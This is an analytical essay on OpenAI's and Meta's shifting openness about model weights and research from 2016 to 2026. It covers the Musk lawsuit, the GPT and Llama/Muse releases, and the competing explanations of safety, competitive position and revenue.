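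The emails fit a third reading better than either of these. The founders seem to have sincerely wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely, and to have seen open research as a way to do that and to recruit. They expected to restrict it as the technology became more dangerous. On this reading, OpenAI didn't deceive people about its basic aim, but it let them believe in a firmer commitment to open research than its founders had made to each other.

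Musk has less basis than anyone else outside the company for saying that OpenAI's retreat from openness surprised him. He received Sutskever's email and approved Brockman's answer to *Wired*. In April 2018, after leaving the board, he replied "Sounds fine" to a draft of the Charter. The other donors and the early recruits may have known much less.

### The lawsuit and its evidence

Most of what Musk's legal campaign revealed about openness came out before the trial. OpenAI published emails in March and December 2024 to rebut his claims, and others came from court filings. Both sides had reason to disclose only the emails that helped them. OpenAI titled its December selection "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", and many passages in it are blacked out. The court's and OpenAI's copies of the emails also sometimes differ. In a September 2017 email, the founders mention a commitment "given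 the non-solicit agreement" in the court's version and "even the non-solicit agreement" in OpenAI's.

The founders met in person, and several emails follow up on phone calls that left no public record, so they may have discussed motives that the emails don't mention. The most reliable evidence is what a writer would have preferred to keep private, such as Sutskever's remark about recruitment, which OpenAI left out of its own summary.

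Musk first sued in February 2024, claiming that the founders had agreed to keep OpenAI's technology open unless safety required otherwise. He dropped that case and brought another in federal court later that year. When the second case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of using his $38 million in donations to build a for-profit business worth $800 billion, according to the Daily Journal. His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

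The trial was therefore mainly about money and control, but one of OpenAI's arguments bears on openness. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had given his money without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported their argument that his donations weren't specific enough to create a charitable trust. If a court accepted this, the promise of openness would be even harder for a donor to enforce than the commitment to being a non-profit, because OpenAI had worded it more loosely.

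The jury never reached that argument. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported the jurors' finding that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

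The jurors answered only the questions about the time limits, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", and Molo maintained that the evidence of a breach was strong. According to PBS, OpenAI's other founders said Musk had known of the company's plans all along. The jury's finding supports them on the restructuring from 2021 onwards, but it doesn't settle what Musk or anyone else had been told about openness in 2015.

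Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Bloomberg Law described the case as going to appeal with its core claims untested, and there seems to have been no ruling so far. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought Musk might struggle, because the date he learned of the plans is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even if Musk won, the appeal judges would probably send the case back for a decision on the charitable trust claim. That claim is about what OpenAI did with the non-profit's assets, so the courts may never decide whether OpenAI was obliged to share its research.

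## OpenAI's releases from 2016 to 2026 set against its rank

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director told the other founders that it would make sense to share less as AI came closer. The company's releases over the next decade show when it shared less and how it compared with its rivals each time. In the table, OpenAI's rank is based mainly on the capability of its models.

| Date | Released | Withheld | Reason given | Standing |
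|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gym, papers | No valuable model yet | Founding promise to share | Newcomer, far behind Google in money and hardware |
| February 2019 | Smallest GPT-2, paper | Full weights, training data and code | Misuse to mass-produce fake or abusive text | Record scores in language modelling |
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 weights | Most of the training data | Little sign of misuse | Others had built larger models |
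| June 2020 | GPT-3, through a paid interface | Weights | Funding, access for small firms, control of misuse | First among language models, by its own account |
| 2021–2022 | Weights of CLIP and Whisper | Weights of GPT-3 | Support for open-source developers | Leading in both models' fields, by its own account |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, through products | Weights, size, data, training method | Competition and safety | Clear leader |
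| August 2025 | gpt-oss weights | Weights of its best models | Customer demand, wider access | Ahead, with a smaller lead |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, in stages | Weights, some hacking-related functions | Danger of cyberattacks | Narrowly first on Epoch's index, behind Anthropic in revenue |

### From free tools to GPT-2

OpenAI gave away most of its early work. Besides Gym, it published code for its training algorithms and, in June 2018, the weights of its first GPT, a small language model. All four explanations fit this period, since OpenAI trailed Google, had nothing to sell and had built nothing that looked dangerous. OpenAI lost little by being open, unless Karpathy was right that publishing mainly helped Google.

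OpenAI predicted in its Charter of April 2018 that it would publish less, citing safety and security without mentioning rivals or revenue. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society. A lab that believes this has a reason to protect its research from competitors, but OpenAI didn't say so publicly. If safety and security were the real reasons, OpenAI should have been able to name a danger whenever it withheld something, and it should have loosened its restrictions when the danger turned out to be small.

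OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 set records on several tests. It answered 70.7% of questions correctly on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%. GPT-2 was far from the best at translation and summarisation, so OpenAI led in only one part of the field.

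OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the size of the full model, which it kept back because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing and called its decision an experiment. Some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that progress in AI is sustainable only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release and noted that OpenAI didn't claim to be confident about the danger.

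OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. By August, it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI released the full model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Survey participants gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already released, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

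The safety explanation fits this sequence well, because OpenAI named a harm, spent nine months looking for it and published when it found little. The position hypothesis also fits, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 while it held the records and published it after others had built larger models. The two explanations are hard to separate because publishing becomes less dangerous and secrecy less valuable when rivals catch up. OpenAI itself counted rivals' ability to build similar models as a reason why release had become safer.

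The need for capital explains less. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and it published the full weights four months after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenAI advertised jobs in both its February and November posts, but companies do that in many announcements, and a lab that only wanted attention had no need to study misuse for nine months.

Seven years later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect. The worry may have been sincere, but OpenAI's first prominent forecast of harm was too pessimistic, so its later warnings about its own models deserve a little less weight.

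### GPT-3 and Microsoft's money

OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-3, differently. It kept the weights private and in June 2020 began selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers send text to the model and receive its replies. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described it as much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark.

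When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations besides large companies could afford to run such a big model, so a hosted service would help smaller ones. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model, but could not recall published weights.

The reason about small firms is the weakest, because OpenAI could have offered a hosted service for them and published the weights as well. The misuse argument is stronger. OpenAI had warned the previous November that text generators would be more likely to be misused as they became more reliable and coherent, and GPT-3 was both. It also reviewed customers' applications before they could go live, which fits a real concern about misuse. But the first reason OpenAI listed was funding, which is the capital explanation.

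OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested that July. In May 2020, according to TechTalks, Microsoft said it had built one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper came out less than two weeks later, and the API followed on 11 June. In September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

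Within about 18 months, OpenAI gained a lead in language models, an investor that wanted a return, and a model that was easier to misuse. Each gave it a reason to stop publishing, and they came too close together for the GPT-3 decision alone to show which mattered most. The decision would have been much more informative if OpenAI had been in the lead or needed money, but not both.

By 2023, anyone could download models better than GPT-3 for free. By the reasoning OpenAI had applied to GPT-2, publishing GPT-3 would then have added little danger. The position hypothesis also predicts publication, since the old weights no longer gave OpenAI an edge. Yet OpenAI released no open-weight language models between GPT-2 and August 2025, so it kept GPT-3's weights private for at least five years. Income explains this only up to January 2024, when OpenAI stopped selling the original GPT-3 models. After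 that, the most likely reasons are the Microsoft licence, fear of lawsuits over the training data, or lack of interest. None of these fits well with the idea that OpenAI shared whatever it safely could.

Some of OpenAI's releases count against the position hypothesis. It published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with captions, in 2021, and of Whisper, which transcribes speech, in 2022. It described both as state of the art, so a leader gave away leading models. Both safety and business reasons can explain this. A transcription tool is harder to misuse than a text generator, and neither model was OpenAI's main product. OpenAI also noted that companies publish weights to promote their brand, recruit staff and attract developers to their technology, and it may have had the same benefits in mind.

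### GPT-4 and "the competitive landscape"

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing even a description of how its flagship model was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications". OpenAI said it would share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of transparency.

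OpenAI was clearly ahead. GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test Habibi used, and the best earlier result was 75.2. The position hypothesis therefore fits, and, unusually, a senior person at the company said how much each reason mattered. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about the missing details. Sutskever answered that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

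Sutskever's statement is unusually frank, and he had little to gain by making it, since the safety reason would have sounded better. It also goes beyond the reason OpenAI gave in the Charter. Safety was still one of the reasons, so the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge went too far in concluding that OpenAI's original charter was dead. But a reader of the Charter would not have expected competition to come first.

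What OpenAI withheld also fits a competitive motive better than a safety one. Knowing GPT-4's parameter count would not help a spammer use the model, but it could help a rival build a similar one. Some rivals might be reckless, so there is a safety argument for withholding the count too, but it is less direct than the one for withholding the weights.

OpenAI's later statements weaken the safety explanation for withholding the weights as well. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI told the government agency that outsiders' ability to strip safeguards from open models had limited consequences for now, because "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". It had tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and found no significant extra risk. OpenAI may not have been sure of this when it released GPT-4, but it still didn't publish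 the weights after reaching that conclusion.

When Vincent asked in 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it is going to be extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. Sutskever had written almost the same thing to his co-founders in January 2016. This weakens the changed-beliefs explanation, in which OpenAI was open until it learned better, though his 2023 answer supports it if taken at face value. The mistake he described was OpenAI's public position, which he had privately expected from the beginning to abandon.

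Sutskever gave a more balanced answer at Stanford that spring. According to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he thought open models keep power from concentrating among those who build AI, but that it would be irresponsible to open-source very powerful future ones. He added that OpenAI was closed even though current models were not that capable. A lab acting only on the safety argument would have stayed open until its models were dangerous.

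OpenAI may also have kept its training data secret for fear of lawsuits. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, some of it probably under copyright, and Vincent asked whether this was the reason. Sutskever replied that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the data definitely contained no pirated material.

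### DeepSeek's R1 and the return to open weights

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's best models did. Eleven days later, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's leaders whether they would release some model weights and publish some research. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Fortune, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

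Altman spoke in terms of principle when he said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" on open source, but in the same session he also said that it would keep building better models and would have less of a lead than in earlier years, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Been On the 'Wrong Side of History' Concerning Open Source* (2025). Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, said the company was thinking about opening older models that were no longer state of the art. OpenAI's newest reasoning models hid their full chain of thought from users, and Business Today (2025) reported that this was to keep competitors from using it as training data. When asked about these models, Weil hinted that OpenAI might show more, but said that showing everything could make them easier to copy.

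The timing suggests that R1 mattered, though Altman was answering a question and didn't choose the moment. Even if he had held this view for years, OpenAI released no open language model in that time until a rival released one that competed with OpenAI's own.

By the end of March, OpenAI had announced that it would publish a language model. Willison (2025) quotes its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, saying that start-ups and developers wanted to adapt models to special tasks and run them on their own machines, some because they needed full control of their data. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune (2025) that value was moving from models to the systems that companies build around them, and that an open model would give OpenAI a presence where customers didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API. Rao had an interest in saying this because Databricks sells such systems,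 but he and Lightcap describe the same commercial motive. Giving a free model to a bank that won't send its data to OpenAI loses no sale and may keep the bank from adopting DeepSeek's.

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and published their weights on 5 August. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

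OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with its own closed models. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it claimed that the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched o4-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model. On OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini, an older small model, and matched or beat o4-mini in competitive programming, general problem-solving and the use of software tools. It did better than o4-mini on health questions and competition mathematics. OpenAI also tested it against o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, but did not claim parity. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. So gpt-oss was close to the best small model OpenAI sold and clearly below its best model overall.

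Comparisons with other open models depend on who did the testing. OpenAI said both models outperformed open models of similar size on reasoning. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), from a British lab, compared them with six other open models on ten benchmarks and placed them in the middle, strong at writing code and weak in languages other than English. The smaller model beat the larger one on several benchmarks, including MMLU. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the larger model is better, so the paper's set-up may have put it at a disadvantage. None of the six rivals had more than 235 billion parameters, which excludes the full version of R1. Neither evaluation suggests that OpenAI gave away a large lead over open models.

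The gpt-oss release also added little danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff played the part of an attacker and retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. Even then, it did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules classify as High. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version without such retraining. OpenAI had used the same reasoning for GPT-2, that a release adds little danger if others have already published something similar.

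The safety explanation therefore accounts for why OpenAI could publish gpt-oss, but not for why it wanted to in 2025, since by its own assessment it could have published models in 2023 or 2024 without special danger. By 2025, the company had come to face competition from free models and demand from customers who wanted to run models themselves.

The simple position hypothesis explains this no better, since OpenAI was still ahead in Altman's view and the models it opened were not its flagship. Habibi's version, which depends on the lead over the best free model, fits both of OpenAI's releases that week. OpenAI gave away the gpt-oss models, which had little or no lead over free rivals, and sold GPT-5, its most capable model. An advocate of the principle explanation can point out that OpenAI didn't have to publish anything, and that Altman told Fortune (2025) he wanted to get AI "into the hands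 of the most people possible". But principle alone would have favoured publishing models like these years earlier.

### 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI trailed Anthropic, a closed rival. Observers considered Anthropic's Fable the benchmark for capability when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. Anthropic also earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

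If the plain position hypothesis were right, OpenAI should have opened up again in this period. Instead it kept GPT-5.6 closed, and none of the nine releases it listed between 9 July and 4 November was an open-weight model. Developers had been asking for one. In the spring, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, had proposed a successor to gpt-oss trained on the output of GPT-5.5.

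This is evidence against the hypothesis, but not strong evidence. OpenAI trailed by a small margin, and only until September, when GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index. A lab that expects to retake the lead within weeks has little reason to change its strategy. A lab can also trail a closed rival and still be well ahead of every free model, and then Habibi's model predicts that it will keep selling.

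OpenAI's finances offer a simpler explanation. Its operating loss in the second quarter was $12.3 billion, according to Gulf News, and it was in a price war with Anthropic. On 29 September it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, at a fifth of Astra's price. A trailing company can also win customers by cutting prices, which, unlike publishing weights, can be reversed and still brings in money.

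Safety played a larger part in how OpenAI released Astra. Wu (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that access began with selected business customers on 3 September and would widen to paying subscribers and the API within days. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which it defines as the ability to find unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI limited some of the advanced functions to approved users.

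The safety reason for secrecy is far more specific here than it was for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Publishing the weights of a model like this would put those abilities beyond anyone's control, and even a lab devoted to openness might refuse to do it. But OpenAI had also kept its far less dangerous models closed. Safety may have become a sufficient reason for secrecy by 2026 without having been the original reason, which is roughly what Sutskever predicted in 2023.

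### Access as a kind of openness

OpenAI says it has kept the substance of its promise. In its 2024 comment, it argued that selling access and offering free or cheap services spreads the benefits of AI widely, and said that it also believes in open weights. It added that it and Microsoft had caught foreign governments' hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

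Altman put this view at the centre of OpenAI's principles in April 2026. He wrote that power over AI could lie with a few companies or with people at large, that the second was much better, and that OpenAI therefore wanted to put general AI in as many hands as possible. The company has some basis for the claim, since by its own count almost a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and in July it offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models. Few of these people could run a frontier model at home even if they had the weights. Sutskever had already interpreted the "Open" in OpenAI's name this way in 2016.

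Critics replied that using a model is different from being able to examine it. After GPT-4's launch, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared the problem to a self-driving car that had never been trained on snow. William Falcon, who runs the start-up Lightning AI, said OpenAI had every right to make a business decision but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever conceded that this had merit. He said everyone would learn more about the models if more people studied them, and that OpenAI gave some institutions access for that purpose.

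The other objection is that keeping models closed gives companies too much power. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding GPT-4's details, but she worried about centralisation and didn't think individual companies should make such decisions alone. Customers of a hosted model depend on the company's prices, rules and goodwill, unlike people who have downloaded a model's weights. OpenAI could catch the hackers only because it controlled access, and the same control lets it decide how everyone else may use its models.

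Wide access to a popular chatbot serves the aim behind OpenAI's early statements about sharing its research, but it isn't what those statements described, especially the firm ones OpenAI made to the tax authorities in 2016. The five principles Altman set out in 2026 include no promise to publish research or weights, although he did promise to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change. OpenAI still has the 2018 Charter on its website, including the unchanged line about publishing most of its research "today".

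## Meta's open models from 2023 to 2026 and its turn to closed ones

Meta's record is a better test of the position hypothesis than OpenAI's, because Meta trailed for most of the period. From 2023 to April 2025 it released its best models openly, but in April 2026 it released a closed flagship while it was still behind.

### Three generations of Llama

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat, and hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on ordinary computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, so it evidently hadn't meant the weights to spread that widely. The leak didn't force Meta to release later models openly, because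 it could have guarded its next model more closely.

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and let most companies use them commercially for free. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which affected only a few giants such as Google and Apple. It also banned using the model's output to train other language models. Llama 3's licence later had the same two conditions. Both protected Meta from competitors, so principle alone doesn't explain them, though they left almost everyone else free to use the model.

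With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta kept the limit of 700 million monthly users but dropped its ban on using Llama's output to train other models. This effectively let others use Meta's best model to build competing ones.

The gap between Meta's models and the best closed ones shrank during these 17 months. By Meta's own figures, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4 on the MMLU test, against GPT-4's 86.4. Llama 2 reached 68.9, still 17.5 points behind. The largest Llama 3.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta became more generous as it caught up, which fits poorly with the position hypothesis. But it had not taken the lead, and under the plain version of the hypothesis a lab may stay open until it does.

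| Date | Model | Terms | Standing against the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers, then a leak | Far behind |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights, free except for the largest companies | 17.5 points behind on MMLU |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | The same, with fewer limits on using its output | Level with GPT-4o on MMLU |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights | Well behind |
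| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | 5 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights | A small model for personal computers |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Level or ahead on some tests, by Meta's account |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, limited commercial terms | Less capable than Muse Wonder |

### Zuckerberg's reasons for openness

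In the open letter he published the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg acknowledged that openness served the company. Selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, he wrote, so publishing Llama didn't cost it revenue the way publishing its models would cost OpenAI. Meta earns its money from advertising, and a better free model could improve the apps that carry the adverts.

Zuckerberg also feared depending on a rival. Meta's apps run on iPhones under Apple's rules, and he described the frustration of building services within those limits. If Meta's products came to rely on another company's closed AI model, that company could limit them in the same way, so he wanted Llama to become a standard. Finally, he expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model wouldn't give away a large advantage.

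Zuckerberg had given investors similar reasons on earnings calls. In April 2023 he pointed out that Meta, unlike some competitors, had no cloud business that depended on keeping such software private, so it gained if the industry adopted its tools. In February 2024 he said that openness helped Meta recruit, and that rivals couldn't copy its products just by having its models. Executives naturally stress profit to shareholders, but he made much the same case to the public.

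In his letter, Mark Zuckerberg also argued that open models would give more people access to AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and let outsiders find flaws. According to Time, he said that if everyone had models of similar quality, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to police deliberate misuse by smaller groups. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, responded that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and said he expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power.

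Meta's public-interest reasons for openness would apply equally to a leading lab, and the one about concentrated power would be stronger. Its selfish reasons depend on its circumstances. Publishing models costs Meta revenue if it starts selling access to them. Openness is less likely to make Meta's models the standard if developers choose other open models, and VentureBeat reported that by late 2025 Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The argument from close competition fails if Meta gets far ahead. Only this last reason depends strictly on rank, and it still applied in April 2026, when Meta closed its flagship model.

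Zuckerberg also predicted in the letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and he gave no hint that Meta would then stop publishing them. A reader could reasonably have taken this as a promise to keep publishing the models once they led, but Llama never took the lead, so Meta never had the chance to keep that promise with it.

Zuckerberg had been more guarded in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, three months before the letter. He said he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that Meta wouldn't release its models if their capabilities changed in kind and it felt that releasing them would be irresponsible. He also said that publishing a model would be a harder economic decision if the model itself became the product, though he didn't think Meta had reached that point. Anyone following him closely therefore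 knew that the promise in the letter had limits.

### Llama 4 and a narrower promise

In April 2025 Meta released two models from its Llama 4 family and previewed a larger one, then delayed its release. Developers gave the released models mixed reviews. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking of chatbots, rather than the one people could download. VentureBeat later wrote of "admissions of gaming benchmarks". Maverick, the better of the two released models, scored 18 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use a year later, when the best models scored 57.

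Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI organisation. In the summer of 2025 he created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had led Scale AI, which prepares training data, and came to Meta as part of a $14 billion deal, according to Quartz. Zuckerberg also pledged billions of dollars and aggressively recruited researchers from competitors, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. Because Meta could hire this way, it had less need of openness to attract researchers.

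Mark Zuckerberg narrowed his promise of open models in *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's letter of 30 July 2025. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "as broadly as possible". But he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted the passage and added, "Bye bye open source." In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

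On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much. He said Meta had always published some models and kept others closed, and would continue to publish leading ones. But he also said some models were becoming too big for most people to use, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. His lab trailed badly at the time, as OpenAI did when Karpathy raised a similar worry in 2018.

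### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the new organisation's first model, on 8 April 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, nearly three times Maverick's score. According to VentureBeat, it trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 53. It beat all three on a test of understanding scientific charts, but scored 42.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the Google and OpenAI models scored about 76.

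Meta knew that it was behind when it closed its flagship model. An unnamed executive told Bloomberg, according to Quartz, that there were gaps, especially in coding, and described the model as "an early data point on our trajectory".

On launch day, the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta's app and website, and selected partners had a private preview of the API. Outside developers could buy access to rivals' best models but not to Muse Spark. Wang wrote that Meta was already developing bigger models and planned to open-source future versions. A Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat that the existing Llama models would remain available but did not say whether Meta would release new ones.

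Meta had also used other companies' open models to train Muse Spark, including Alibaba's Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google, according to Quartz. Meta said this was common in the industry and that it used strict safeguards. It took advantage of its rivals' openness to build a model it didn't share. Companies can be tempted to do this whenever they don't have to share in return, whether they are leading or trailing.

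### Open weights again, for some models

Meta resumed publishing weights four months later, on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Meta compressed the model from about 55 gigabytes of memory to under 20, small enough for a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case the closed model Muse Spark. Users therefore received some of Spark's abilities without its weights.

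The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending widely shared AI. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. In the essay, which Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes, he wrote that Meta was still "strongly supportive of open source" and would "resume releasing some" open models now that its new labs were running. Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks. This was its most advanced model on the market at the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*.

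Meta kept this promise after nine weeks, but by then it had a better model to sell. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, a closed model. Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Wonder and its larger version, Muse Wonder Full, were "true frontier models", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Meta claimed to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on selected tests. That is a weaker claim than leading overall, particularly because Meta chose the tests. It charges up to $200 a month for Muse Wonder Full.

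Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The title's claim covers only US models, so Chinese ones may be better. The new licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free.

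Since then Meta has launched Muse Ember, a small model for routine tasks, on its paid API. Meta says in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's comparable model on the Artificial Analysis index at about a third of the cost. Meta now sells models at the top and bottom of its range, which it didn't do when Zuckerberg wrote the 2024 letter.

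### Why Meta closed while it was behind

Meta's releases from 2023 to 2025 fit the position hypothesis, because Meta trailed and published its best models. Muse Wonder also fits if Meta's claims about it are right. Muse Spark doesn't fit, because Meta was still fourth on the index when it kept the model closed, and a simple version of the hypothesis predicts that it would have published it.

The simplest alternative explanation is that Meta's business changed, since a company that plans to sell a model soon has good reason not to give it away first. Zuckerberg had said that publishing Llama cost Meta little because it didn't sell access, and had told Patel that the decision would be harder if the model became the product. Within a few months of Muse Spark's release, Meta was selling access and the model had become a product. Quartz reported that Meta was already considering paid subscriptions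 and an API for partners when it launched the model. Meta announced the Meta Model API with Muse Spark 1.1 in July and began charging for its flagship in October.

Meta's spending may also help explain its turn to closed models. It planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, about three times what it spent in 2024. Subscriptions could help pay for this, while a free model would bring in money only indirectly. Meta's shares rose 6% after the launch of Muse Spark, but investors may have been welcoming a better model rather than a closed one. Spending alone can't explain the decision, because Meta was already spending heavily in 2024, when it published a model that matched GPT-4o.

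The quality of Meta's models may explain why it made the change when it did. Few customers would have paid for Llama 4, given its reception, but Muse Spark was close enough to the leading models that Meta could hope to sell its successors. This fits Qiu and colleagues' model. It fits Habibi's less well, because the best free models by 2026 were Chinese ones that had overtaken Llama 4, and Meta's lead over them in April may have been small.

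The position hypothesis could also explain why Meta closed Muse Spark if it took into account the rank a lab expects to reach, not only its current one. Meta wasn't in the lead, but it was spending to get there and may have expected to succeed soon. It would then have expected to give up more by keeping its promise, even before it overtook anyone. But outsiders can't observe a lab's expectations, and without an independent measure of them, this version could explain a lab's decision to close its models at almost any rank.

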